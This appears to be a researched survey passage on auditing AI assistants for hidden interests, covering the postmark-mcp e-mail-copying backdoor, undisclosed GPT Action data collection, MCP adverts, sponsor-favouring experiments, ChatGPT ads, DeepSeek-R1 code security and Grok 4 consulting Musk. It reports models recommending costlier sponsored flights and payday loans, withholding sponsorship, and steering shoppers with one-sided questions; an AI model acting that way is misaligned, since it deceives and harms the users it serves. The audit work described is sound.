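It is unclear how many people the backdoor affected. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in use, and treated each as an organisation sending 10 to 50 e-mails a day. This gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied e-mails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, which is compatible with Koi's weekly figure because the package was online for no more than about ten days. But some of those downloads were of clean versions, and one developer may account for several, so the backdoor affected fewer than 1,643 organisations, and probably far fewer. Neither Koi nor Postmark says how many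 e-mails reached the outside address.

The 15 clean versions of postmark-mcp covered about two days, which left little time to build trust. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September. Koi warned that a tool like this can work properly for months before it turns malicious, which may be true of other tools.

Users still can't rely on the sites that list MCP servers to catch such packages. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launch data-stealing software before the agent calls any tool.

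### What GPT Actions collect and what their policies disclose

Most tools aren't malware, but they may still collect data that their developers don't disclose to users. Researchers have studied this most closely in OpenAI's GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers adapt for a purpose such as planning meals. Some GPTs contain Actions, which connect them to other companies' services. The developer of an Action has to list the data it collects, usually with a description in ordinary language, and link to a privacy policy. An auditor can compare the list with the policy without running the Action.

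In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) compared the data that 4,592 Actions collect with the Actions' privacy policies. They found these Actions in 119,274 GPTs collected in May 2024. About 83% of the Actions came from someone other than the GPT's own developer. A language model sorted the data into 145 types and checked whether each Action's policy mentioned the types it collected. For 5.8% of the Actions, the policy covered every type. The paper describes these disclosures as clear, but its detailed results also count vague ones. For almost half of the Actions, the policy covered more than half of the types.

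The 5.8% figure is probably somewhat too low. When human reviewers checked a sample, they found that about 13% of the disclosures the language model had flagged as missing or wrong were adequate. One such mistake is enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%.

The researchers also tried some of the GPTs. One, Healthy Chef, suggested recipes and contained two Actions. The Action for the recipe service Spoonacular received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other belonged to Adzedek, an advertising service, and received the user's whole query, including health details it didn't need. ChatGPT's interface did not show which Actions a GPT contained, so a user had no easy way to find out about Adzedek or look up its policy.

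Two later audits suggest how much of this is excessive collection and how much is poor documentation. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 data fields they use. About 35% of the fields could carry sensitive or personal information, and only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies disclosed this completely. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared the data each GPT collected with what the GPT was supposed to do. Of 1,568 GPTs that used outside services, 738 passed on users' queries, but only eight collected personal data, such as e-mail addresses, that they did not need.

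These results are compatible, since a weather service needs to know the user's city whether or not its privacy policy says so. Many developers also seem to have been careless. Wu and colleagues found empty privacy policies, a few that consisted only of a tracking pixel, and GPTs that still contained OpenAI's example Actions for weather and a pet shop. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found working links to privacy policies for 92 of 109 outside domains. One of the broken links was a placeholder. A missing policy leaves the user equally uninformed whether the developer was careless or deceptive, but it is weak evidence that the developer meant to hide something.

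Like analysis of an app's code, these audits mainly show what could be sent. An Action may have a field for an e-mail address but never receive one. The comparison can also miss data that an Action collects only when it runs, and Carrillo and colleagues explicitly exclude what recipients later do with the data.

### Counting adverts in tool results

Adzedek's Action was an early example of advertising inside an agent's tools. In November 2026, Shahrooz Pouryousef and three colleagues searched for paid content across public MCP servers and published the results in *Ads for Agents*. They gathered 332,130 addresses from sources such as server directories, package libraries and advertising networks, and could connect to 101,363 of them without a login.

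The team then sent the servers harmless queries that a language model had written for each tool. They called only tools that appeared to be read-only, based on the operator's declaration or a word such as "search" in the tool's name. They also avoided tools that might expose private data or charge an advertiser. About 39% of the tools met these conditions, and nearly half of those returned a usable result.

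Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. For these, the team downloaded 122,656 packages and searched the code for advertising networks, sponsored labels and affiliate codes, which identify who earns a commission when someone buys through a link. They did not install or run any packages. Language models then checked the matches, because a word such as "sponsor" may refer to the sponsor of a clinical trial.

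The researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 of the open servers (0.57%) and in 52 of the packages (0.04%). Only 226 of the 579 servers returned adverts during the tests. The other 353 had descriptions that mentioned sponsored or affiliate content.

The real numbers are probably higher. Another 159,724 servers required a login, and two of the largest directories blocked the team's crawler. The researchers sent their queries on only a few dates and from one location. They also did not call tools that place orders or make bookings, where commissions would be an obvious source of income. They estimated that 496 servers return adverts, more than twice as many as they confirmed. They based this estimate on a language model's labels for samples of servers, including some without any suspicious keywords.

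On the other hand, code in a package shows only that the package can insert adverts, and some of the 52 packages may have hardly any users. The census counts every server equally, so the percentages don't measure how often people's agents receive adverts. One popular shopping server could deliver more adverts than hundreds of rarely used ones.

The researchers identified 173 advertising networks for AI agents, but server operators had inserted at least 54% of the adverts. The team could not tell who had inserted another 42%. Most of the operators' adverts were affiliate links. An affiliate link does not necessarily change what the agent recommends, because an operator may add its code to a product that would have appeared anyway. Sponsored items are additions to the results, so they are more likely to change the recommendation, but the team could attribute only 197 of them to operators, on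 nine servers.

### What the adverts reveal

The researchers checked 6,499 adverts for five kinds of information, based on American and EU guidance on advertising.

| Information supplied with the advert | Share of adverts |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
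| Reason for choosing this advert | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

The 9.3% figure somewhat understates disclosure, because a note that the operator earns a commission can be as informative as the word "sponsored". The advertiser's name is less helpful, since an unpaid search result would often name the seller too.

The addresses of 64.9% of the links did not reveal where they led, usually because they pointed to a redirect on the operator's own site. Redirects are a normal way to count clicks, so they don't show that an operator is hiding anything improper. But an agent has to open such a link to find out which shop it is recommending. The researchers didn't open any links, to avoid registering false clicks. Browser blocklists would not help much, as the main list for adverts matched only 4.5% of the links.

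The team also ran a differential test on 171 tools to see whether the adverts depended on the query. They measured the overlap between two sets of adverts by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Identical queries had an average overlap of 0.94, which served as the baseline for variation between runs. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent, for example by adding "buy" and "online", lowered it by 0.40. The effect varied widely between tools, and changing the topic had no effect on 45% of them. The query did not affect whether a tool labelled its adverts.

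The researchers recorded what each server sent but did not pass it through an assistant, so we don't know what users would see. A model might repeat a sponsored label, leave it out or ignore the advert. In controlled experiments by other researchers, models instructed to favour a sponsor sometimes concealed the sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest replaying their recorded results through real assistants to measure how often the assistants keep the labels.

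### A label for every paid item

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard advertising label to MCP. With each paid item, the server would send a label identifying it as sponsored and giving the advertiser, the reason the item was chosen, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The assistant's software could display the label beside the item, so the user would see it even if the model left it out of the answer. They want the label in the protocol because many operators insert their own adverts, and a rule that only advertising networks followed would miss those adverts.

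The label would depend on operators marking their own adverts honestly, and they have a reason not to, because experiments cited in *Ads for Agents* found that agents are less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". An auditor could catch some unlabelled adverts by looking for affiliate codes and redirects. But if a hotel privately pays an operator for a higher position and the result contains an ordinary link, neither the label nor the link would reveal the payment. The label would also miss any preference that comes from the assistant's system prompt or the model's training.

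If a model reads twenty search results and recommends one hotel in a sentence, it can be hard for the software to work out which result's label belongs with that sentence. Showing all twenty labels would be safer, but users might stop reading them.

The proposal covers only what a tool returns. A correctly labelled hotel advert could still come from a company that keeps the user's remark about surgery, and a package like postmark-mcp would have no adverts to label. Pouryousef and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether servers with adverts request more of the conversation than comparable servers, or share it with other companies.

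## Product advice: testing whether a chatbot favours a sponsor

An operator can also make a chatbot favour a sponsor without any outside tool, by writing the preference into the system prompt. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington wrote such prompts to see whether models would follow them. Other teams have studied deployed products, where they can see the answers and adverts but not the system prompt.

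### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a travel-booking assistant. The system prompt told them that some airlines paid the booking site a commission and suggested prioritising those airlines' flights, without insisting on it. The user wanted to fly on a certain route and date, and the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline can't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting.

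Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

The researchers measured concealment in a second experiment, in which the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored flight instead. On average, 65% of these replies didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. "Concealment" here means only that the reply didn't mention the sponsorship, not necessarily that the model was trying to hide it.

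| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Did not disclose the sponsorship (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover different users and reasoning settings. Of these five models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsor least often but almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it suggested a sponsored alternative, while Grok showed the opposite pattern. A single score for how well a model serves its user would hide this difference.

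The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users with well-paid occupations (64% of the time) than to poorer users (49%). The paper is inconsistent about Gemini 3 Pro, giving its rate for poorer users as both 27% and 0%. Only 0% fits the model's other reported figures, a 74% rate for richer users and an average of 37%.

To find out what affected the choice, Wu and colleagues also told the models the user's wealth and the site's commission rate. They fitted this equation to the results:

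P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights are cₙ and cₛ, the user's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. A high α means the model tends to recommend the sponsor regardless of the sums involved, β measures how much it takes the user's extra cost into account, and γ does the same for the site's commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. This suggests that the models were following the instruction to favour sponsors, with limited allowance for the user's budget, more than maximising the site's income. Even when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time.

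The most worrying results concern payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. The researchers told ten models to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then posed as someone in financial trouble and asked for advice. Nine models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, but Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time, which shows that a model can receive a sponsor's instruction and not act on it.

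Operators can also tell a model to put the customer first, but this doesn't always work. Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Newer models may behave differently from those in the study.

### What a second team could reproduce

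Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They wrote their own software from the published description, and their first version produced badly wrong results because of three faults:

- **The judge ran out of space.** Another language model classified each reply, but the software let it write only 64 tokens (short pieces of text). Some judges used them all on reasoning and returned no verdict. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when the team expected about 65%.
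- **The software missed some answers.** Several models returned their answer in a field that the software didn't read, so it saved an empty reply.
- **The judge read too much.** It saw the model's reasoning as well as the reply, and counted the words "Sponsoring Partners" in the reasoning as disclosure to the user. Concealment came out at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

These faults were in the new software, not the original study's. But the original paper doesn't describe the settings that would have prevented them, so another careful team could easily make the same mistakes and conclude that models hardly ever favour sponsors or nearly always disclose them.

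After the corrections, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to richer users, but the difference was statistically significant for only three individual models. GPT-3.5's recommendations again depended strongly on the user's wealth and hardly at all on the commission.

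One of the original study's main findings held up less well. Only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsor more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original. GPT-4o recommended it in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in the original study, a rate Maier and colleagues calculate from the paper. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

The choice of judge may also explain some of the differences between the studies. Maier and colleagues had three judges classify the same replies from the open-weight models. The sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. A gap of twenty points between two studies may therefore be due more to their judges than to the models they tested.

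Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5 was 0.81, close to the original 0.86, but this agreement may be a coincidence. The original table seems to give α as a probability, while the new 0.81 is the number inside σ, which corresponds to a probability of about 69%. Every α in the original table lies between 0 and 1, and all three coefficients are zero for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning. In the equation, zeros would mean a 50% chance of recommending the sponsor, yet in the main experiment this version of Claude never recommended it to richer users.

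The payday-loan result was even more extreme than in the original. The two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. But the software counted any reply that contained a lender's name or words such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against the loans. The team checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors affected fewer than 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if the software had classified all 30 correctly, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

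Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do. When the user asked the model to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the sponsored rate for the open-weight models fell from 47% to 1%. The paper's title overstates the table's effect, since the user also told the model to choose by price. Without the table, a similar instruction to pick the cheapest suitable flight reduced the rate to 2.4%. Asking for the cheapest option is useful when buying a flight, but less so when choosing a doctor or a laptop, where the cheapest option may not be the best.

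Both studies show that many models will favour a sponsor when the system prompt suggests it, but neither shows that any company gives its chatbot such a prompt.

### Asking the same question three times

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 requests for product recommendations from published collections of chatbot conversations. They submitted each request three times under each of five conditions: ChatGPT's website, Gemini's website, the API for each, and AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above some Google search results. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced an answer. Most of the missing answers were AI Overviews, which appeared in only 134 of 351 searches.

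To measure how much the answers varied, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, the shared items as a fraction of all the different items in two answers:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a chatbot recommends headphones from Sony, Bose and Apple. Asked again, it recommends Sony, Sennheiser and JBL. One of the five brands appears in both lists, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. Identical lists would have an overlap of 1.

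ChatGPT's mean overlap between repeated answers was 0.178, slightly less than in this example. Gemini's was 0.287 and AI Overviews' was 0.421. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overviews answer.

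One odd answer doesn't prove that a chatbot favours a sponsor. If ChatGPT recommends a Samsung phone today and a different brand tomorrow, the change may have nothing to do with Samsung's advertising budget. An auditor has to ask the same question many times and compare how often each brand appears.

An auditor may need hundreds of answers to detect a sponsor's influence. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a brand in 30% of its answers, and sponsorship raises this to 40%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, an auditor would need about 350 answers with the sponsorship and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

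ChatGPT also sounded much surer of its advice than its answers justified. It stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A user who asks only once might take this for a settled opinion, although the next answer could easily recommend a different product.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test whether adverts affected the recommendations. They used ChatGPT without logging in, but OpenAI had introduced adverts for logged-in users. Anyone who wants to test this can still use the study's results as a baseline for random variation.

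### Why an API test may miss the consumer product

Researchers often test chatbots through an API because it lets them choose the model and easily send thousands of questions. To find out whether the API gives the same results as the chatbot's website, the team sent each question to both, usually less than a fifth of a second apart. They then compared which sites the answers cited.

| Answers compared | Sources shared, ChatGPT | Sources shared, Gemini |
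|---|---|---|
| Consumer website, repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Consumer website and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12.0% of their sources. Some of that difference is random, since even two answers from the website shared only 26.0% (first row), but the difference between website and API is clearly larger than this random variation. In 60.9% of the comparisons, they had no source in common. The API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while the website cited more technology publications such as TechRadar.

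These figures concern sources, not the recommended products, and the researchers can't say what caused the gap. ChatGPT's website didn't show logged-out users which model it was using. The researchers asked the chatbot which model it was and chose that one for the API, but they couldn't verify the answer, so the website and the API may have used different models.

A more basic problem for an auditor looking for sponsored advice is that developers who use the API write their own system prompts, as in the flight experiment. If OpenAI added a sponsor's name to the system prompt behind ChatGPT's website, a test through the API would probably miss it.

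The sources cited under an answer also show little of what the chatbot had available. According to data from ChatGPT's API, its searches returned an average of 37 pages per answer, but the answers cited only about three. An auditor could see a list of respectable reviews without knowing why the other pages were left out.

### Who sees adverts in ChatGPT

In August 2026, Emma Lurie and three colleagues published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first audit of ChatGPT's adverts. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts that imitated users with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds. From more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 adverts by 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three adverts per hundred conversations, but adverts were more common when people asked about products, appearing in 10–14% of those sessions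 according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who cite the same audit.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see adverts. The odds of seeing one were 2% lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to almost two thirds lower over a difference of $50,000. The audit can't show whether OpenAI or its advertisers intended this, or whether something else about the accounts caused it. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out.

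They also found that the adverts were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. This is good evidence that users can tell which part is the advert, but it doesn't show that the answer above the advert would have been the same without it.

SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, has a larger dataset. Its *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports adverts on 12,974 of 50,006 commercial queries. ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of these cases. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* compares this with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode.

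These numbers are mildly reassuring about ChatGPT but not conclusive, because a chatbot can recommend a company's product and cite a magazine's review of it instead of the company's website. The figures also lack a control for how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised. The higher figure for Google has the same problem, since companies that advertise heavily may also have websites that are more useful as sources.

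### Testing OpenAI's promise

When OpenAI began testing adverts in February 2026, it promised, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." In March, it repeated in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that answers would remain independent and unbiased. It does, however, use the topic of the conversation to choose adverts, and may also use past chats and the user's earlier responses to adverts.

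OpenAI has since described the advertising system in more detail. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language-model system interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction and places the advert. This is stronger evidence about how a conversation affects the adverts than about whether advertising affects the chatbot's replies.

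The business has also grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. In February, OpenAI ruled out adverts near sensitive topics such as health, but by August it allowed some health adverts, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. That change concerned where adverts may appear, so it did not break the promise about answers, but it means that a test from the first months of the programme may already be out of date.

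Evidence from inside OpenAI could refute the promise directly, for example a system prompt instructing ChatGPT to prefer advertisers or a training process that rewards answers for increasing advertising income. Outsiders would have to look for effects on the answers. Free users can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could randomly assign many free accounts to have adverts on or off, ask them the same questions, and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. A consistent difference would be strong evidence against the promise.

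If there were no difference, OpenAI could still be favouring advertisers in everyone's answers, including those of users who see no adverts. An auditor could look for this by comparing recommendations before and after a company starts to advertise. But companies often advertise when they launch a better product or cut a price, which might earn them more recommendations anyway. Willing advertisers could solve this by switching their campaigns on and off on random dates.

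A comparison of recommendations could also miss influence earlier in the conversation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model asked a simulated shopper a question, and another recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. In one example, the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, a rival's are better in another respect, and both have the same battery life. The first model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the rival's advantage can only answer "comfort", and the second model then recommends the sponsor's headphones.

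Explicitly instructing the first model to ask such one-sided questions raised the sponsor's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the model to remain helpful, changed nothing. Li used only 40 artificial cases and doesn't claim that any shopping service does this. A judge model checked 20 recommendations made after one-sided questions and rated all of them consistent with the shopper's answers, even though five were clearly poor choices for the shopper. An audit of ChatGPT would need to examine its questions too, since 82% of its answers that recommended products in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' study also asked a question.

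Tests from outside can never fully confirm the promise, because finding no difference only shows that any effect is too small for the test to detect. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check for subtle changes to answers without access to the training data and the fine-tuning process. An inspector with that access could check whether information about advertisers enters ChatGPT's training, system prompts or product searches. The inspector would have to return regularly, because OpenAI could change any of the three after a visit. EU law may help researchers get some of this access now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine.

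## DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4: answers that depend on who is named

A model could favour a sponsor, a government or its maker. An auditor can test for this by changing only the person or group that a request mentions. In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike ran this test on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and reported that it wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned groups and places that are politically sensitive in China. A few months earlier, users of xAI's Grok 4 saw it look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about politics. Many people took both cases as signs that a model was serving someone other than its user.

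### 121 versions of a system prompt

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, such as handling a database or encrypting data. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the researchers added phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company" and "based in Taiwan". They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, making 30,250 requests per model. They ran DeepSeek's published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app or servers could not affect the results.

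Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 of the answers by hand. For 91% of those, the model and the employee agreed on whether the code was vulnerable.

CrowdStrike gave some results to the Washington Post two months before publishing its own report. The table combines both sets, with the earlier figures taken from Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

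| Added to the system prompt | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1% |

CrowdStrike's summary describes an increase of "up to 50%". The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 43%.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes called Falun Gong "a sensitive group", planned the program in detail, and then replied only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike ran the bare model, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

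### How much of the difference could be chance

Each version of the prompt produced at most 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), and fewer if the model refused some. For a rate of 27.2%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the margin for the difference between the two is about 7.4 points. The 8.2-point rise is only just outside it, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. This calculation treats all 250 answers as independent. Five answers to the same task probably resemble one another, which makes each rate less certain, although comparing the prompts task by task could recover some precision.

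A 3% probability would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one addition. Among 120 altered prompts, three or four would differ this much from the plain one by chance, even if no addition had any effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because the company gives the Tibet figure for only one very specific scenario.

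The comparison also changes two things, adding both an industrial control system and Tibet. A better control is the same industrial system with no location, for which the earlier figure was 22.8%. Mentioning Tibet raises that by 4.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The two figures appeared two months apart and may not come from exactly the same data, but the 43% rise probably exaggerates the effect of the word "Tibet".

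CrowdStrike has stronger evidence than its headline example. It reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, apparently across several scenarios. Its list of additions suggests that each of these appeared in 12 versions of the prompt, which would give up to 3,000 answers and a much smaller margin of error. However, CrowdStrike doesn't publish the combined rates or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The Islamic State result is also unlikely to be due to chance. The model refused 61% of requests for the group overall. Even if it refused the same share of these requests, the gap between 42.1% and 22.8% would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

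The judge model is another source of uncertainty. Random mistakes by the judge would mostly hide a real difference, but if the word "Uyghur" in a program's comments affected its ratings, that could create a false one. CrowdStrike doesn't describe removing such words before giving the code to the judge.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about the safety of AI-written code. This makes independent replication more important, though it isn't a reason to reject the findings. The report lists the additions to the prompt but not the 50 tasks or the judge's instructions.

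### Attempts to repeat the test

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts with a colleague to reproduce the result. They used a judge model with 20 tasks, then simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, then tests of general coding ability, and finally a public set of 282 security tasks that software graded without a judge model. They saw no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control.

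These tests were too small to refute CrowdStrike's finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, an auditor needs about 410 answers with the trigger and 410 without it. The 20 tasks, run five times each, gave only 100. The judge also rated about 85% of the answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two teams were evidently using very different tasks or standards. gersonkroiz acknowledges that neither of the two people who ran these tests had a background in security.

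The refusals are harder to reconcile. In the tests of general coding ability, DeepSeek-R1 worked normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to "a Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike used a much milder phrase, and the model refused nearly half of those requests. The kind of task and the copy of the model each team used may both matter.

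A larger experiment, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), found no clear effect of irrelevant context on code security. It compared code that six models wrote with and without a stated setting, such as a nuclear plant or a hospital. Scanning software flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of those with a setting, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the eight industries differed significantly from the neutral prompts. However, the prompts did not mention political groups, and the study could reliably detect only changes of about nine percentage points or more in any one industry, so it could have missed an effect the size of CrowdStrike's Tibet figure. DeepSeek-R1 also returned usable code for only 43% of the prompts.

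No published study seems to have repeated CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek's later models. Researchers have tested V3.2 and V4 Pro for favouritism towards DeepSeek itself, but those tests don't measure whether the models write safe code for a Tibetan bank.

### Sabotage or a side effect

Some American commentators saw the result as a security threat from the Chinese state. The think tank FDD (2025) linked it to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood telling Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

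CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for compliance taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Those associations may have made its work worse in general, which would be an example of emergent misalignment.

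Two studies provide good evidence for the political training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with ten questions about Taiwan's status. The model failed all ten in both Chinese and English, and repeated official Chinese positions in its reasoning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used white-box access (access to the model's internal computations) and identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature inside DeepSeek-R1. Neither study connects this training with insecure code.

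The pattern of the flaws also counts against sabotage. A saboteur would want working code with a weakness that no one else knows about. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for a financial institution in Tibet that was not valid in the programming language. In another, it built a website for Uyghurs that left the administration page open to everyone. CrowdStrike found no comparably severe flaws when it asked for a football fan club's site. The highest published rate of flawed code was for Islamic State, a group that many governments and AI companies would also refuse to help. This suggests that the flaws come from negative associations the model learned about certain groups, rather than from a plan to harm China's opponents in particular.

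Tom's Hardware mentions another innocent possibility, that the training data contained better code from American projects than from Tibetan ones. This could explain some differences between places, but not the refusals.

Other models' answers also depend on who is named. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate the same policies when different governments endorsed them. When the models had to justify their scores, GPT-5 gave policies an average of 82.2 if the United States endorsed them and 70.2 if China did, while Claude Sonnet gave 72.0 and 53.9. DeepSeek's scores barely differed between endorsers until it had to give reasons. GPT-5 and Claude could have learned this preference from what people write about China, without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it.

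A model's answers can also depend on where it is hosted. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models and measured how far each model's answers differed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon's. Neither version stood out on sensitive American subjects. The filters or instructions on DeepSeek's service may therefore cause much of the unusual behavior its users see, in addition to anything in the weights. CrowdStrike's results apply to the model alone, so code written through DeepSeek's app could be better or worse.

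### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that its displayed reasoning sometimes included a search for Musk's views. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes, he asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for his posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". It answered "Israel".

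The behaviour was not consistent. Willison cites another user who asked the same question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead, then answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok did not cite Musk in most of the news agency AFP's tests.

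Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and found an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but none to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody intended this.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a second post, Willison (2025) records another new instruction, which told Grok not to search the web or X when asked about its own identity or preferences.

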